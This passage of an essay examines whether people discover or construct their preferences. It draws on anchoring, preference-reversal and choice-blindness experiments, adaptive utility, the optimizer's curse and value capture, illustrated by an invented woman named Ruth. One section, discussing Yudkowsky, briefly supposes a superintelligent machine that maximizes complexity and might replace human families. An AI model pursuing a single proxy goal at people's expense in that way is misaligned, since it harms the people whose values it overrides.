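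This counts against discovery, though nine trials in 25 minutes gave participants little time to learn. Ariely and colleagues also found that early suggestions had more influence than later ones. They played 44 students three different noises and suggested a price for each, either 10, 50 and then 90 cents or the same prices in reverse. By the third noise, everyone had heard all three prices. Students who had started at 10 cents still asked for 45 cents on average, compared with 63 cents for those who had started at 90. The researchers think that a person treats her first answer as a precedent and keeps her later answers consistent with it. Her choices then seem to come from a stable preference, even if the starting point was arbitrary.

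However, the suggestions may have changed the price people put on the noise without changing how much they minded it. In another experiment, the suggested price came from three digits of each of 90 students' social security numbers. Students with numbers above the median asked for $5.76 on average, and the rest asked for $3.55. They then ranked the noise against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or dropping an ice cream, and their numbers made no detectable difference to the ranking. This fits construction better than self-fulfilment, since the students seem to have made up the price without changing how much they disliked the noise.

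An arbitrary question can sometimes affect whether people want an experience, not only the price they put on it. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005), in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, argue that people may not know whether an experience is good or bad even after sampling it. They asked some students whether they would pay to hear a poetry reading, and others whether they would attend if someone paid them. The students who had been asked about paying were later more willing to attend for free than those who had been asked about being paid.

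Attempts to repeat the original results have had mixed success. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis reported very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. Tufano (2008), in *Are ‘True’ Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, suggested arbitrary prices from 5 pence to £1.25 to 200 people and found no significant effect on how much they then asked for. He suspects this was because his participants answered yes or no to a list of prices, whereas earlier participants had to come up with a figure.

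### The same bets, chosen and priced

Slovic's main evidence comes from people whose answers changed with the method of asking. In a study that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, gamblers considered two bets, using chips worth 25 cents:

- The safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24.
- The riskier bet gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

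Gamblers considered two bets, one riskier than the other, that would each earn nine chips on average. When they chose between the bets, they split about evenly. But when they stated the lowest price at which they would sell each one, about 88 per cent asked more for the riskier bet. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87 per cent put a higher price on the one they had turned down.

Slovic explains that people who set a price for a bet tend to start from the amount they could win and adjust it down too little, whereas people who choose between bets pay more attention to the chance of winning. In later experiments, such reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent when the prizes were things like cinema passes and dinners instead of cash. This supports the explanation, because the prize should influence the price more when both are sums of money.

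Plott himself had tried to make these reversals disappear. He and David Grether listed thirteen possible faults in the earlier experiments, one of which was that psychologists had run them. They designed new experiments to address these faults, but the reversals persisted. Other researchers eventually eliminated them in markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

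A gambler who loses money whenever her answers conflict has a good reason to make them agree. She could do this by raising her price for the safer bet or by switching her choice to the riskier one. A defender of discovery can point to her later consistency as a success, and Braga and Starmer (2005), in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*, consider an interpretation on which such anomalies are errors in stated preferences. But even if one of her answers was an error, she can't tell from the penalty which one it was, so her consistency isn't evidence that she has found out what she wanted.

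### Six rounds of vinegar

Tufano directly tested whether experience in a market reveals preferences or shapes them. He randomly assigned 200 participants to 32 small markets in which they could be paid to drink a mixture of vinegar and the soft drink Lucozade. In each of six rounds, participants stated the highest payment they would refuse. The middle figure in each market became the price, and those who had stated less drank 60 millilitres and were paid that price.

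People were assigned to markets at random, so average bids should have stayed similar across markets if people were discovering how much they disliked the drink. If prices were shaping their bids, the averages should have drifted apart as people in each market adjusted to a different price. In the first round, the market a person was in accounted for 17 per cent of the variation in bids, about what chance would produce with groups this small. By the sixth round, it accounted for 57 per cent.

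Tufano also used a simple formula for how a bid changes between rounds:

new bid = old bid + θ × (last price − old bid)

If θ is 0, people ignore the price, and if it is 1, they copy it. His estimate was 0.77, which would mean that people moved their bids about three-quarters of the way to the price each time. That is probably too high, because someone whose bid happens to be unusually high in one round will tend to bid lower in the next, whatever the price was. The growing differences between markets are better evidence, because random fluctuations would not push whole markets apart.

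This result counts against Plott's hypothesis, although the participants may have learned only what other people charge for drinking vinegar. Tufano didn't ask whether those in high-priced markets found the vinegar more disgusting. In *Revealing preference discovery*, Ferreira and Gravel call the wider evidence for discovery mixed.

### Discoveries people never make

In *Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019) asked what would happen if Plott were right but trying something new meant giving up something familiar. They had 646 people shop online for invented fruits with fixed values between 50 and 80 points, which were worth real money. Shoppers started with a rough guess at each fruit's value and saw its true value after buying one unit. In every round, they could instead buy bread, which they knew was worth 65 points.

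Shoppers who had 20 rounds tried most of the goods, but only half of these shoppers tried every good. By the end, their choices had largely settled, and 86 per cent tried nothing new in the final three rounds. About a third had tried everything that looked better than bread and still missed a fruit that was better. So stable choices don't show that a person has finished learning what she likes.

The shoppers also became too pessimistic. Their guesses were accurate on average at the start but about two points too low after 20 rounds. A shopper who overestimated a fruit bought it and discovered the mistake, while one who underestimated it often didn't buy it. Similarly, one trip can correct Ruth if she wrongly thinks she would love a cabin, but if she wrongly thinks she would hate singing in a choir, she may never join one and find out.

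The experiment can't show that real preferences work this way, because the researchers had set the values and the software revealed them. It does show that discovery predicts agreement only about things people try. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2025) reach the same conclusion mathematically in *A Theory of Preference Discovery*, where choices eventually stabilise, but not necessarily at a person's true preferences.

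Trying something may also create a taste for it. Chapman and Gneezy (2024) distinguish discovering a preference from acquiring a taste, and both from forming a habit, which can change someone's motivation without changing her preferences. Someone who dislikes coffee in January and loves it in June could have done any of these. If she had been suited to coffee all along, she should have found out within the first few cups, so a slow improvement over months suggests an acquired taste. If she drinks it every morning with no more pleasure than before, she has probably only formed a habit.

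### Liking what one has chosen

In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm published an experiment that seemed to show choices changing preferences. People rated several items, chose between two that they had rated about equally, and then rated them again. The chosen item's rating tended to rise and the rejected one's to fall, which psychologists call the spreading of alternatives. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. A person who has given up something good can reduce this discomfort by deciding that it wasn't so good.

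Researchers used versions of this design for more than fifty years before Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that it could produce spreading even if nobody's preferences changed. Ratings are imprecise, so a later choice can reveal a preference that the first ratings missed.

Suppose a hundred people each rate a blue mug and a green mug 6 out of 10. Forty of them do like the mugs equally. The other sixty were slightly off in their ratings. Thirty of them like the blue mug at 7 and the green one at 5, and thirty have the opposite preference. Everyone then chooses a mug, and the sixty choose the one they prefer. If everyone rates the mugs again, this time accurately, the sixty give 7 to the mug they chose and 5 to the other, and the forty again give both mugs 6. The average rating of the chosen mug has risen from 6 to 6.6, and that of the rejected mug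 has fallen from 6 to 5.4, although everyone likes both mugs as much as before.

Researchers can measure this effect by having a comparison group rate everything twice before choosing. A choice can't influence ratings already given, so any spreading in that group must come from imprecise ratings. Only the additional spreading among people who choose after the first rating but before the second is evidence that choosing changed what they liked.

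Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, argue that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof is incorrect as stated, though it can be recovered in part. Their objection applies to the claim that stable preferences always produce spreading in Brehm's design. Even if they are right, the older experiments don't establish that preferences changed, because spreading can easily arise without any change, as in the mug example.

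Better designs suggest that choosing does have some effect on preferences. In one, researchers led people to believe that they had chosen between holiday destinations shown too briefly to see. These "choices" couldn't reveal existing preferences, yet people later gave higher ratings to the destinations they thought they had picked. A follow-up found a difference in ratings two to three years later. *Choice both affects and reflects preferences* (2014) and *Past Decisions Do Affect Future Choices* also addressed Chen and Risen's criticism and reached the conclusions in their titles. In 2021, Enisman and colleagues pooled studies that avoid the flaw and found a moderate average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations.

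These experiments therefore support self-fulfilment, at least when the options are similarly liked to begin with. They give no reason to think that Ruth could make herself love a coach tour by choosing it once.

### Opinions people never expressed

The secret swaps in choice-blindness experiments can also test whether people come to prefer what they think they chose. In one study of faces, people who had accepted a swapped photograph, and so formed a false belief about their own preference, were more likely to choose that face when they saw the same pair again.

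In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tried this with political opinions. They asked 140 people about current issues and covertly changed some of the answers to the opposite side. Some participants only had to confirm the altered answers, while others also had to give arguments for them. Participants corrected about half of the changes. When they rated the issues again, later in the session and a week afterwards, their attitudes had shifted towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among those who had argued for them. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same results.

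People with weak opinions may be less likely to notice a changed answer, and their answers may drift more from week to week anyway. This could explain some of the shift, but it can't easily explain why giving arguments made such a difference. Someone who thinks of three good reasons for a tax may find them convincing, even though she came up with them to defend an answer she never gave. Or she may remember a week later that she "supported" the tax and want to be consistent. Her rating would then have changed more than her attitude, and another rating scale couldn't distinguish the two explanations.

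Changes in behaviour are more convincing evidence than questionnaire answers. In *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences*, researchers falsely suggested to 180 people that egg salad had made them ill as children. A significant minority came to believe it, and these people ate less egg salad, both soon afterwards and four months later. A false belief about their past, not directly about their tastes, had changed what they were willing to eat.

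### Experiences that change the person who judges

Some experiences might change a person's values far more than a questionnaire could. Normally, a person makes a decision by imagining what each option would be like for her, judging how good that would be, and allowing for how likely it is. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that the possibility of such changes undermines this method for some of life's largest decisions, such as whether to have a first child.

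She gives two reasons. Someone who has never had a child can't judge how good having one would be, because she can't know what it is like, just as someone who has never seen colour can't know what it is like to see red. Having a child may also change what she cares about most, so even with a perfect forecast she would be unsure whether to judge the result by her present values or by those she would have as a parent.

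Paul illustrates this with an invitation to become a vampire. All your friends have accepted and say they love it, but they are vampires now and admit that you can't understand until you join them. Their enthusiasm shows that vampires like being vampires. Paul suggests that in such cases, people can choose based on whether they want to find out what the new life is like and who they would become.

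Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher who works on decision theory, replies that a person can treat her own future values as one more thing she is uncertain about. Suppose Ruth is considering living alone in the cabin for good. She can't picture the tenth year, but she might learn that six in ten people like her who made such a move rate their lives at 8 out of 10, and the other four rate them at 3. The average is 6, which she can compare with her rating of her present life. This answers much of Paul's worry about ignorance. Gilbert's speed daters, for example, predicted how much they would enjoy a date more accurately from another woman's report than from their own imagination.

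The worry about changing values is harder to address, because those ratings come from people the move has already changed. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes giving some weight to a person's values at different times. Suppose Ruth now rates the solitary life 4 and her present life 7, but after the move would rate them 8 and 3. If her present and future values count equally, the solitary life wins by 6 to 5. If her present values count for 70 per cent, her present life wins by 5.8 to 5.2. Ruth can use the method to work out what follows from each set of weights, but she still has to decide how much weight to give the values she would have after the move.

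Even if Ruth moved and came to love living alone, her present rating of 4 could be an accurate estimate of what she values now. A mother who says "I was wrong to think I didn't want children" may have been right about herself until the child arrived. Lawlor's Katherine is in a better position, because she already has a son and therefore has a parent's values when she asks about a second child.

### True afterwards, false when made

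A statement that helps to create a preference may be false when someone makes it and true by the time anyone checks. Suppose Ruth's liking for solitude is 4 out of 10 in September, when she tells her friends it is 8, and each time she says this, her liking moves a quarter of the remaining distance to 8. After she has said it once, her liking is 5, so her error has shrunk from 4 points to 3. After she has said it five times, her liking is just over 7. A researcher who tested her then would find her fairly accurate, and might wrongly conclude that she had known herself well in September.

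More generally, if a preference moves a fraction k of the way towards a statement, a later test finds only (1 − k) times the original error. When k is 1, a wild guess looks like perfect self-knowledge. The experiments don't provide a value of k for something like solitude, and it is probably small for most settled values. But even a small k can matter if Ruth has been telling the same story about herself for twenty years.

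The same process can make an accurate report look wrong. Someone might truthfully say that she supports a tax, then fail to notice that researchers have reversed her answer. If she then argues against the tax, she may oppose it a week later. A researcher who saw only her original answer and her new attitude might think she had misjudged her own opinion.

When people construct a preference on the spot, they have no earlier preference to report. A student who offers $56 for a keyboard may be right that she is now willing to pay that much. But she is wrong if she says it was worth $56 to her before anyone asked, because it had no particular dollar value to her then. Moran thinks speaking is often a way of making up one's mind, and when it is, a statement of preference can be true as soon as the speaker makes it. This may be the case with "I want to go in April", but not with "I have always loved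 being alone", because a decision today doesn't change what the speaker loved last year.

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by observing choices before they ask for a report, as Morris and colleagues did. Ruth announced her love of solitude before she booked the cabins, so the bookings are weak evidence that the announcement was true when she made it. Better evidence would be how she spent her free evenings the previous spring. If she spent most of them at her sister's, she was probably wrong about herself in September, even if she now lives alone happily.

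## What is lost when an estimate is treated as the value itself

Ruth still doesn't know whether she values solitude, but she has to make plans. After the restless evening in the silent cabin, she put the chance that she does at about 57 per cent. Suppose she can spend a free week in the cabin or with her sister. The cabin is worth 9 to her if she values solitude and 2 if she only wanted a rest from her office. The visit is worth 5 either way. Weighting 9 and 2 by their probabilities gives an estimate of 6 for the cabin, so she should choose it. She would make the same choice if she forgot that 6 was an estimate and took it for the cabin's actual value to her.

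### When the mistake costs nothing

Treating the estimate as the value itself is harmless here because Ruth chooses once and can't learn anything before choosing. She is unsure which of two utility functions is hers, the one that puts the cabin at 9 or the one that puts it at 2. The best she can do is average the two and pick the option with the highest average, which is what she would do if the average were her true utility function.

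However, averaging only makes sense if both sets of numbers use the same scale. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) notes that in standard decision theory, a person's preferences fix her utility function only up to a positive affine transformation. If you multiply all its numbers by the same positive number, or add the same amount to each, it still describes the same preferences, even between gambles.

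Suppose we multiply by ten the numbers for a Ruth who only wanted a rest. The cabin is now worth 20 to that Ruth and the visit 50. She still prefers the visit, and nothing about her has changed. But if we average these numbers with the original ones for a Ruth who values solitude, the cabin comes to about 14 and the visit to about 24, so the visit now wins. (Adding a constant would have done no harm, because it would have raised both averages equally.)

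Ruth therefore needs a reason to think that a point means the same on both hypotheses. She has such a reason if the numbers measure how much she would enjoy the week. She could also look for something she would value equally in either case, such as a good night's sleep, and use it as the unit. This is harder for a woman wondering whether to have a child, because motherhood might change how much she values almost everything, and the choice of unit could then determine which option comes out better. The examples below assume a common scale.

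### What a trial is worth

Treating an estimate as the value itself leads to worse choices when a person could learn more before committing herself. Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot introduced a theory of such choices, called adaptive utility, in the 1970s. In this theory, a person is uncertain about her own utility function at first and revises her beliefs about it as she experiences the results of her choices. *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* (Cyert and DeGroot 1987) describes early exploration as worthwhile for the information it yields. *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility* (Houlding 2008) remarks that the theory had received little attention since Cyert and DeGroot introduced it.

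Suppose Ruth has two job offers. Job A, at her old office, is worth 5 to her. In job B, she would be the only warden of an island nature reserve. She knows what the work involves, but not whether she would like it. She thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that it would be worth 10 to her and a 60 per cent chance that it would be worth nothing. Her estimate for job B is therefore 4, so if she had to choose today, she should take job A.

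Now suppose she can try the island first. She would lose 1 in pay and trouble, but she would learn whether job B suits her. She would then take job B and get 10 if it does, or take job A and get 5 if it doesn't. On average she would get 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7, or 6 after subtracting the 1 lost on the trial, compared with 5 for taking job A at once.

If Ruth treated 4 as the value of job B, she would see no point in the trial, because she would expect to come back from the island and take job A anyway, having wasted 1. She would be right about a job she knew was worth exactly 4. Job B differs from that job only in that she is uncertain of its value, and she ignores this uncertainty when she treats the estimate as the value.

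The trial adds 2 to her expected value before subtracting what she gives up for it, so she should be willing to give up as much as 2. That figure depends on how confident she is before the trial.

| Chance that job B suits her | Estimate for job B | Best choice without a trial | Most that a trial is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | Job A | 0.5 |
| 20% | 2 | Job A | 1.0 |
| 40% | 4 | Job A | 2.0 |
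| 50% | 5 | Either | 2.5 |
| 60% | 6 | Job B | 2.0 |
| 90% | 9 | Job B | 0.5 |

A trial is most useful when the two jobs look equally good, because it is then most likely to improve her choice. It can also be worth doing when job B already looks better, because it might keep her from taking a job she would hate.

Real trials are seldom so conclusive. If the island gave Ruth the right impression only 80 per cent of the time, she could expect 6 instead of 7. Subtracting 1 for the trial would leave her with 5, no better off than if she had taken job A at once. A trial might also change what she values.

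Exploring is also more worthwhile early on. Suppose the values are per year, and the only way to try job B is to work there for the first year. Ruth then expects 4 that year instead of 5, but 7 in each later year instead of 5. If she has only one year left before she retires, she should stay at the office. With two years left, trying job B is better by 11 to 10, and with ten years left, by 67 to 50. Similarly, the shoppers in Delaney and colleagues' experiment who settled on bread without trying a better fruit would have lost more the longer they kept shopping.

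### Looking more closely at what one wants

A person can sometimes learn about her values without a trial, by thinking about exactly what she wants. I. J. Good published a theorem in 1967 showing that free evidence about the world can't lower a rational person's expected utility under certain conditions, including that her actions don't affect the facts in question. London and Mohseni prove a similar result for value refinement, their term for dividing an option into more specific versions and judging each one.

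Suppose Ruth values "a week alone" at 6, but hasn't asked herself whether she means a week in the country or a week at home with the phone off. She thinks one of these would be worth 8 to her and the other 4, but she doesn't know which. If she leaves this vague and is equally likely to end up with either, she can expect 6. If she first works out which she prefers, she gets 8.

The proof generalises this example. London and Mohseni assume that a person's present valuation of an option equals the value she expects, on average, to give it after refining it, and that she thinks versions of the option might differ in value. Since the better of two unequal versions is always worth more than their average, she can expect to gain by finding out which is better. They conclude that people should treat their utilities as provisional hypotheses and "refine, then maximize".

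Suppose an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and both claim it. Each thinks "I want the orange", so any share for one is a loss for the other. On reflection, the arborist wants the seeds, to grow more trees, and the baker wants the rind for her pastries. If they skip this reflection, they may miss that both can have everything they wanted.

Refinement can also sometimes remove the need for a common scale. Ruth might think of renting a quiet cottage in her sister's village, which could be worth 9 to her if she values solitude and 6 if she only wanted a rest. On either hypothesis, the cottage is at least as good as the cabin and better than the visit, so it is the best choice whatever unit she uses. London and Mohseni prove a similar result for someone torn between two values, such as honesty and compassion. They show only that refinement may produce an option that is best by both values,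 and often it won't.

The theorem is less reassuring for people than for the ideal agent it describes. Thinking harder about posters led Wilson's participants to choose ones they later liked less. Someone who expects reflection to mislead her in this way doesn't meet London and Mohseni's assumptions, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that reflection will help her.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

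Even when estimates are right on average, the one someone picks for being highest tends to be too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses this problem in business decisions, but it arises whenever people use uncertain estimates to choose between options, including estimates of how much they would value different lives.

Suppose Ruth imagines three new ways to spend her retirement: keeping bees, moving to Portugal and learning the cello. Each would in fact be worth as much to her as her current life, a value we can call 0. Her estimates of their value have random errors that follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so she is as likely to undervalue each plan as to overvalue it. But she will pick whichever plan looks best, and it probably looks best because she has overvalued it. On average, her estimate of that plan's value is about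 0.85 too high.

The overestimate grows with the number of options. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a post on LessWrong, quotes a textbook passage explaining that with thirty plans instead of three, the average overestimate is about 2. A person who imagines many alternative lives should therefore expect her favourite to be considerably worse than it looks.

The problem shrinks if the options really differ in value, since the best one is then more likely to have the highest estimate. A simulation error made Smith and Winkler's original figures exaggerate how fast it shrinks, so the figures below come from their 2007 correction.

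| Gap between the true values of the three options | Average overestimate of the option chosen | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

For a gap of 1, the original paper had given an average overestimate of only 0.22.

If all three of Ruth's plans are worth 0, she loses nothing by choosing one over another. But she does lose out if she relies on the size of her estimate, for example by selling her house and moving to Portugal because she thinks life there is worth 1.5 more than her present one. When Portugal turns out to be only as good as home, she might blame her disappointment on a change in her values or on the neighbours, although she should have expected some disappointment from the start.

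### Correcting the estimate

The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is to treat each estimate as uncertain evidence and combine it with what one believed beforehand, using Bayes' rule. If the true values and the errors both follow normal distributions, the calculation is simple:

revised estimate = prior average + w × (estimate − prior average)

w = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true values of such options, and σ is the standard deviation of the errors in the estimate. If the true values vary as much as the errors do, w is one half, and an option that looks 4 points better than average is probably only 2 points better. The true values of Ruth's three plans don't vary, so w is 0 and every revised estimate is 0, which is correct.

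When all the estimates are equally reliable and share a prior, this lowers Ruth's expectations without changing which option she picks. It can change her choice if some estimates are less reliable. Suppose her holidays are worth 5 to her on average, with a τ of 2. She has been on many walking holidays and estimates the next at 7, with a σ of 1. She has only imagined a sailing course, which she estimates at 9, with a σ of 4. The formula revises the walking holiday to 6.6 and the sailing course to 5.8, so she should go walking.

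A commenter on the LessWrong post demonstrated the same effect with boxes of gold coins. One box had an almost exact estimate of 50 coins. Nine others had very rough estimates, the highest of which was 60. The commenter then revealed that each of the nine held 45.

Other commenters were less satisfied. One couldn't see which prior a person was supposed to use, and another worried that the correction might just hide old mistakes, because it depends on earlier judgments about values and errors that could be wrong. They have a point, but a person can often learn something about both her values and her errors from her own record. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of a similar article that appeared a year after Smith and Winkler's, notes that both articles used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, in which the whole set of options helps to determine the prior for each one.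 If Ruth has expected twenty holidays to be worth 8 or more, and they mostly turned out to be worth about 5, she has a fair idea of how much to lower her estimate for the next one.

She could also re-estimate the option that came out on top. If the new estimate's errors are independent of the old one's, it won't share the bias that came from picking the highest estimate. Ruth's uncertainty about sailing is a reason to try it for a weekend rather than spend her summer on the course.

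### Captured by a measure

A person can also lose sight of a value by letting a simple measure take its place. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this "value capture" (*Value Capture*, 2024). It begins with someone whose values are rich and subtle, or still forming. In her surroundings she meets a simplified version of one of them, often a number, and it comes to dominate her reasoning without her adapting it to her own life.

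Nguyen's opening example is a European holiday that one of his relatives took with two old friends, John and Shelley. She had looked forward to museums, operas and long dinners. But John and Shelley wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps, and refused to go to the opera because it involved too little walking. They also cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily step goals. Nguyen guesses that they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

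People can use a measure without treating it as the value itself. Nguyen imagines wanting to be healthy in a sense that is hard to put into words, but that includes feeling less clumsy after too much time at a laptop. He takes up step-counting because he needs an easy daily target. After a few months he asks whether he is happier and his body works better. If so, he carries on, and if not, he tries something else. He calls this a controlled use of a proxy. Someone who counts steps but never asks this question is treating an estimate of her health as health itself.

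The person may not notice the difference, because what she says about her values can stay the same. Nguyen describes an academic who would always have said he cared about truth and understanding. But over the years he comes to judge his articles by how often others cite them, and starts writing the kind that get cited often. If asked what he valued, he might give a true answer that no longer guided his work. In other cases the measure replaces the value altogether, as when someone enters a career for joy and ends up caring only about money.

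Nguyen also draws on a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before a magazine began to rank the schools, applicants often had to think about what they wanted from a legal education, because different schools had different missions. After the rankings appeared, online discussions suggested that most applicants simply wanted to attend the highest-ranked school they could. Nguyen accepts that some of them were being practical, since employers care about rankings too. It is hard to tell from a discussion board how many had stopped asking themselves what they wanted.

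His main argument is that institutions design measures to suit their own needs. He borrows an example from the historian Theodore Porter. People in England once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than in poor country, and only someone who knew the area could say how big it was. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a distant official can use it easily, but he can't tell from the acreage whether a family can live on the land. Similarly, anyone can compare two step counts, but they leave out whatever a particular person enjoys about moving.

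Nguyen argues that people find values that fit them by living with a goal for a while and noticing how it goes. When he took up rock climbing, he at first tried to do harder and harder climbs, as most beginners do, and it made him miserable. He then began to look for elegant climbs and to do them with as much control as he could, and he came home happy. If he had let the difficulty scale settle what he valued in climbing, he would probably have given up a sport he loves.

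### What can be said for the measure

However, many people buy a step counter because they know it will push them to walk, and it does. The game designer Jane McGonigal, whom Nguyen cites, praises turning dull tasks into games because it makes them fun. If a person wants to exercise but lacks the willpower, a device that gets her out of the house seems to give her more control over her life.

The trouble can't simply be that the value comes from outside, because people get most of their values from parents, friends and the culture around them. Nguyen argued in an earlier version of his paper that value capture violates autonomy, but he dropped that argument because it couldn't withstand the work of philosophers, many of them feminists, who hold that autonomous people are shaped by their relationships.

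Nguyen now accepts that value capture is sometimes worth it, and compares it with outsourcing, which is quick and convenient but leaves you with something made for everybody. He thinks this drawback remains even when people consent. Someone who clicks "agree" on a software licence can't change its terms, and a Fitbit's owner likewise can't change what it counts. His worry seems right for people who already have, or could easily develop, a richer idea of what they want from exercise. But for someone who would otherwise spend the evening on the sofa, a target of 10,000 steps may be much better than a subtle idea of health that she never acts on. She would lose little by checking every few months whether the target was still doing her good.

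### Professing a single principle

People can also simplify their values in words while still acting on all of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Fake Utility Functions* (2007) is about people who believe they have found one principle from which all other values follow. He kept meeting them because he worked on how to give a superintelligent machine good goals, and many proposed a single goal they thought would be enough.

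One such goal was complexity. When someone asks its supporter about a mother's love for her child, he replies that the machine would encourage it, because the relationship between parent and child is complex. Yudkowsky points out that a machine built to maximize complexity would also check whether something else was more complex, and might replace the family with that. He also notes that the supporter is defending complexity by saying that it leads to love. If complexity were all the supporter valued, he would defend love only as a means to complexity, and would be content to lose it if it didn't serve that purpose.

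Suppose Ruth says that all she has ever wanted is peace of mind. Her sister asks whether she matters to Ruth too, and Ruth answers that their Sunday lunches bring her peace. Yet Ruth wouldn't give up the lunches for a pill that brought her more peace. She values her sister, and has described this as part of wanting peace.

The direction of a person's argument is only a clue. Someone may point to love because his listener cares about it, just as a sincere hedonist might recommend pleasure to a doctor by mentioning its effect on blood pressure. Asking what he would do if he had to choose between the principle and the other value, as with the pill, reveals more. A principle can also sometimes be the better guide. One commenter recommended trying to compress one's morality into as few explicit values as possible and looking for where the result fails. He often found that he needed to change his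 morality rather than the explicit values.

Yudkowsky thinks human values are far too complicated for this kind of summary, which he compares to squeezing a large computer file into ten bits. That doesn't conflict with Wentworth and Lorell's account of values, since even the shortest description of what a person finds rewarding might need several pages.

Ruth can live with her fake principle for years without losing anything, because her real values still determine what she does on Sundays. She loses something when she starts to obey the principle, or when somebody else believes she holds it. A brother who wanted to give her what she had asked for might tell the family to leave her alone.

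Another commenter on the post objected to utility functions in general, arguing that an agent that maximises one will never knowingly change it, so nothing it experiences can change what it thinks is important. This is a fair criticism of an agent that treats its current estimate as its utility function, but an agent that follows Cyert and DeGroot can change its mind about what is important while still trying to satisfy the same utility function.

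### The case for leaving an estimate alone

People still need not question their values every day. Passing moods affect each new comparison, so someone who acts on every one will make bad choices even if she is right on average. Suppose Ruth's present job suits her better than another by 1 point, and every evening she compares the two with an error whose standard deviation is 1 point. The other job will look better on about 16 per cent of evenings. If her errors are independent and she resigns the first time it looks better, there is an 82 per cent chance that she will resign within ten evenings. If she instead writes down each comparison and acts on the average of ten, the chance that she chooses the wrong job is less than one in a thousand.

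Long projects need even more patience, because the evidence along the way can be so poor. Suppose a medical student is exhausted during exams and wishes she had studied something else. She would probably feel this way whether or not she would love being a doctor, so her misery is weak evidence of whether she would. If she reconsidered her choice every time she felt this way, she would be unlikely to finish the course, and some things she values may be available only to people who finish. Friendship is similar, since few people would want a friend who kept reconsidering the friendship.

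Promises are different, because they give a person a reason to act that doesn't depend on her estimate. Suppose Ruth agrees to look after her niece's dog for a year and finds by March that she doesn't much like dogs. She should change her mind about dogs, but she still has to look after this one until the year is up. Her niece made plans because Ruth had promised, and would have been foolish to do so if Ruth had promised to keep the dog only as long as she enjoyed it.

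These are good reasons to keep one's plans steady, but they don't require anyone to be certain about her values. The student can think it 70 per cent likely that medicine suits her, decide not to reconsider until the summer, and work as hard as someone who has no doubts. If she instead persuades herself that she is certain, she won't see any reason to reconsider in the summer.

### When reopening the question pays

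London and Mohseni give a rule for a simple case in which each round of reflection takes the same effort and brings a smaller expected gain than the last. A person should continue until the expected gain from the next round isn't worth the effort, and shouldn't begin if even the first round isn't worth it. To apply this rule, she has to estimate how likely she is to be wrong, how much she would gain by changing course and how long she would benefit from the change.

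Suppose Ruth is 95 per cent sure that her work suits her. If it doesn't, she could gain 2 points a year by moving. A careful review would give her the right answer, but she would lose 1 point by doing it. With five years left before she retires, the expected gain from the review is 0.05 × 2 × 5 = 0.5 points, so she shouldn't do it. With twenty years left, the expected gain is 2 points, so she should. If something raises her doubt to 20 per cent, the review is worth doing even with five years left. These figures ignore what she would lose by moving, which would have to be subtracted from the gain.

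So it makes sense for a person to review her larger commitments at long intervals, and otherwise only when something happens that would be surprising if she were right about herself. A bad mood in a damp cabin isn't surprising, whatever she values. It helps to decide beforehand what would count as surprising, because it is easy to find excuses afterwards. If Ruth has another restless third evening, in a cabin that is warm, silent and comfortable, and the odds are the same as before, her confidence that she values solitude should fall from 57 per cent to about 31. She would then estimate the value of a week in the cabin at about 4.2, and should spend the next one with her sister.

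## Who can be said to be right about a person's preferences

Ruth's sister has said for years that Ruth hates being alone, and Ruth now thinks it only about 31 per cent likely that she values solitude. Her sister may well have been right about Ruth, but that wouldn't have given her the authority to plan the holidays.

"She is right about what she wants" can mean several things, and an invented smoker makes them easier to separate. Helen is fifty-eight, smokes twenty cigarettes a day, and tells her doctor that she doesn't want to quit. Someone who says that Helen is right about this may have any of these in mind:

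- She is sincere, and believes what she told the doctor.
- What she said is true, because she would in fact rather go on smoking than stop.
- She is better placed than anyone else to know, which is what Byrne calls privileged access.
- The decision is hers.

Helen may be sincere when she says she is content to smoke, and still be wrong. She has tried to stop three times, and may be mistaking her dread of a fourth failure for contentment. Her husband, who watched all three attempts and knows that she keeps a box of nicotine patches in a drawer, may be a better judge than she is of whether she is content.

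A smoker may also say something true about her preferences without believing it. Suppose she thinks she wants to quit, because all her friends say that any sensible woman would, but tells her doctor that she doesn't, just to annoy him. If she would in fact much rather smoke, what she meant as a lie is true. Her husband, who has seen how cheerfully she turns down every offer of help with quitting, may already have known that she would rather smoke.

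Or she may know, from thoughts she has told nobody, that she longs to stop, but deny it so that she can leave the surgery. Nobody is better placed to know what she wants, but her statement is insincere and false.

None of these stories settles who should decide. In all of them, Helen may smoke in her own garden, and a nurse may take her cigarette away on a ward with oxygen cylinders.

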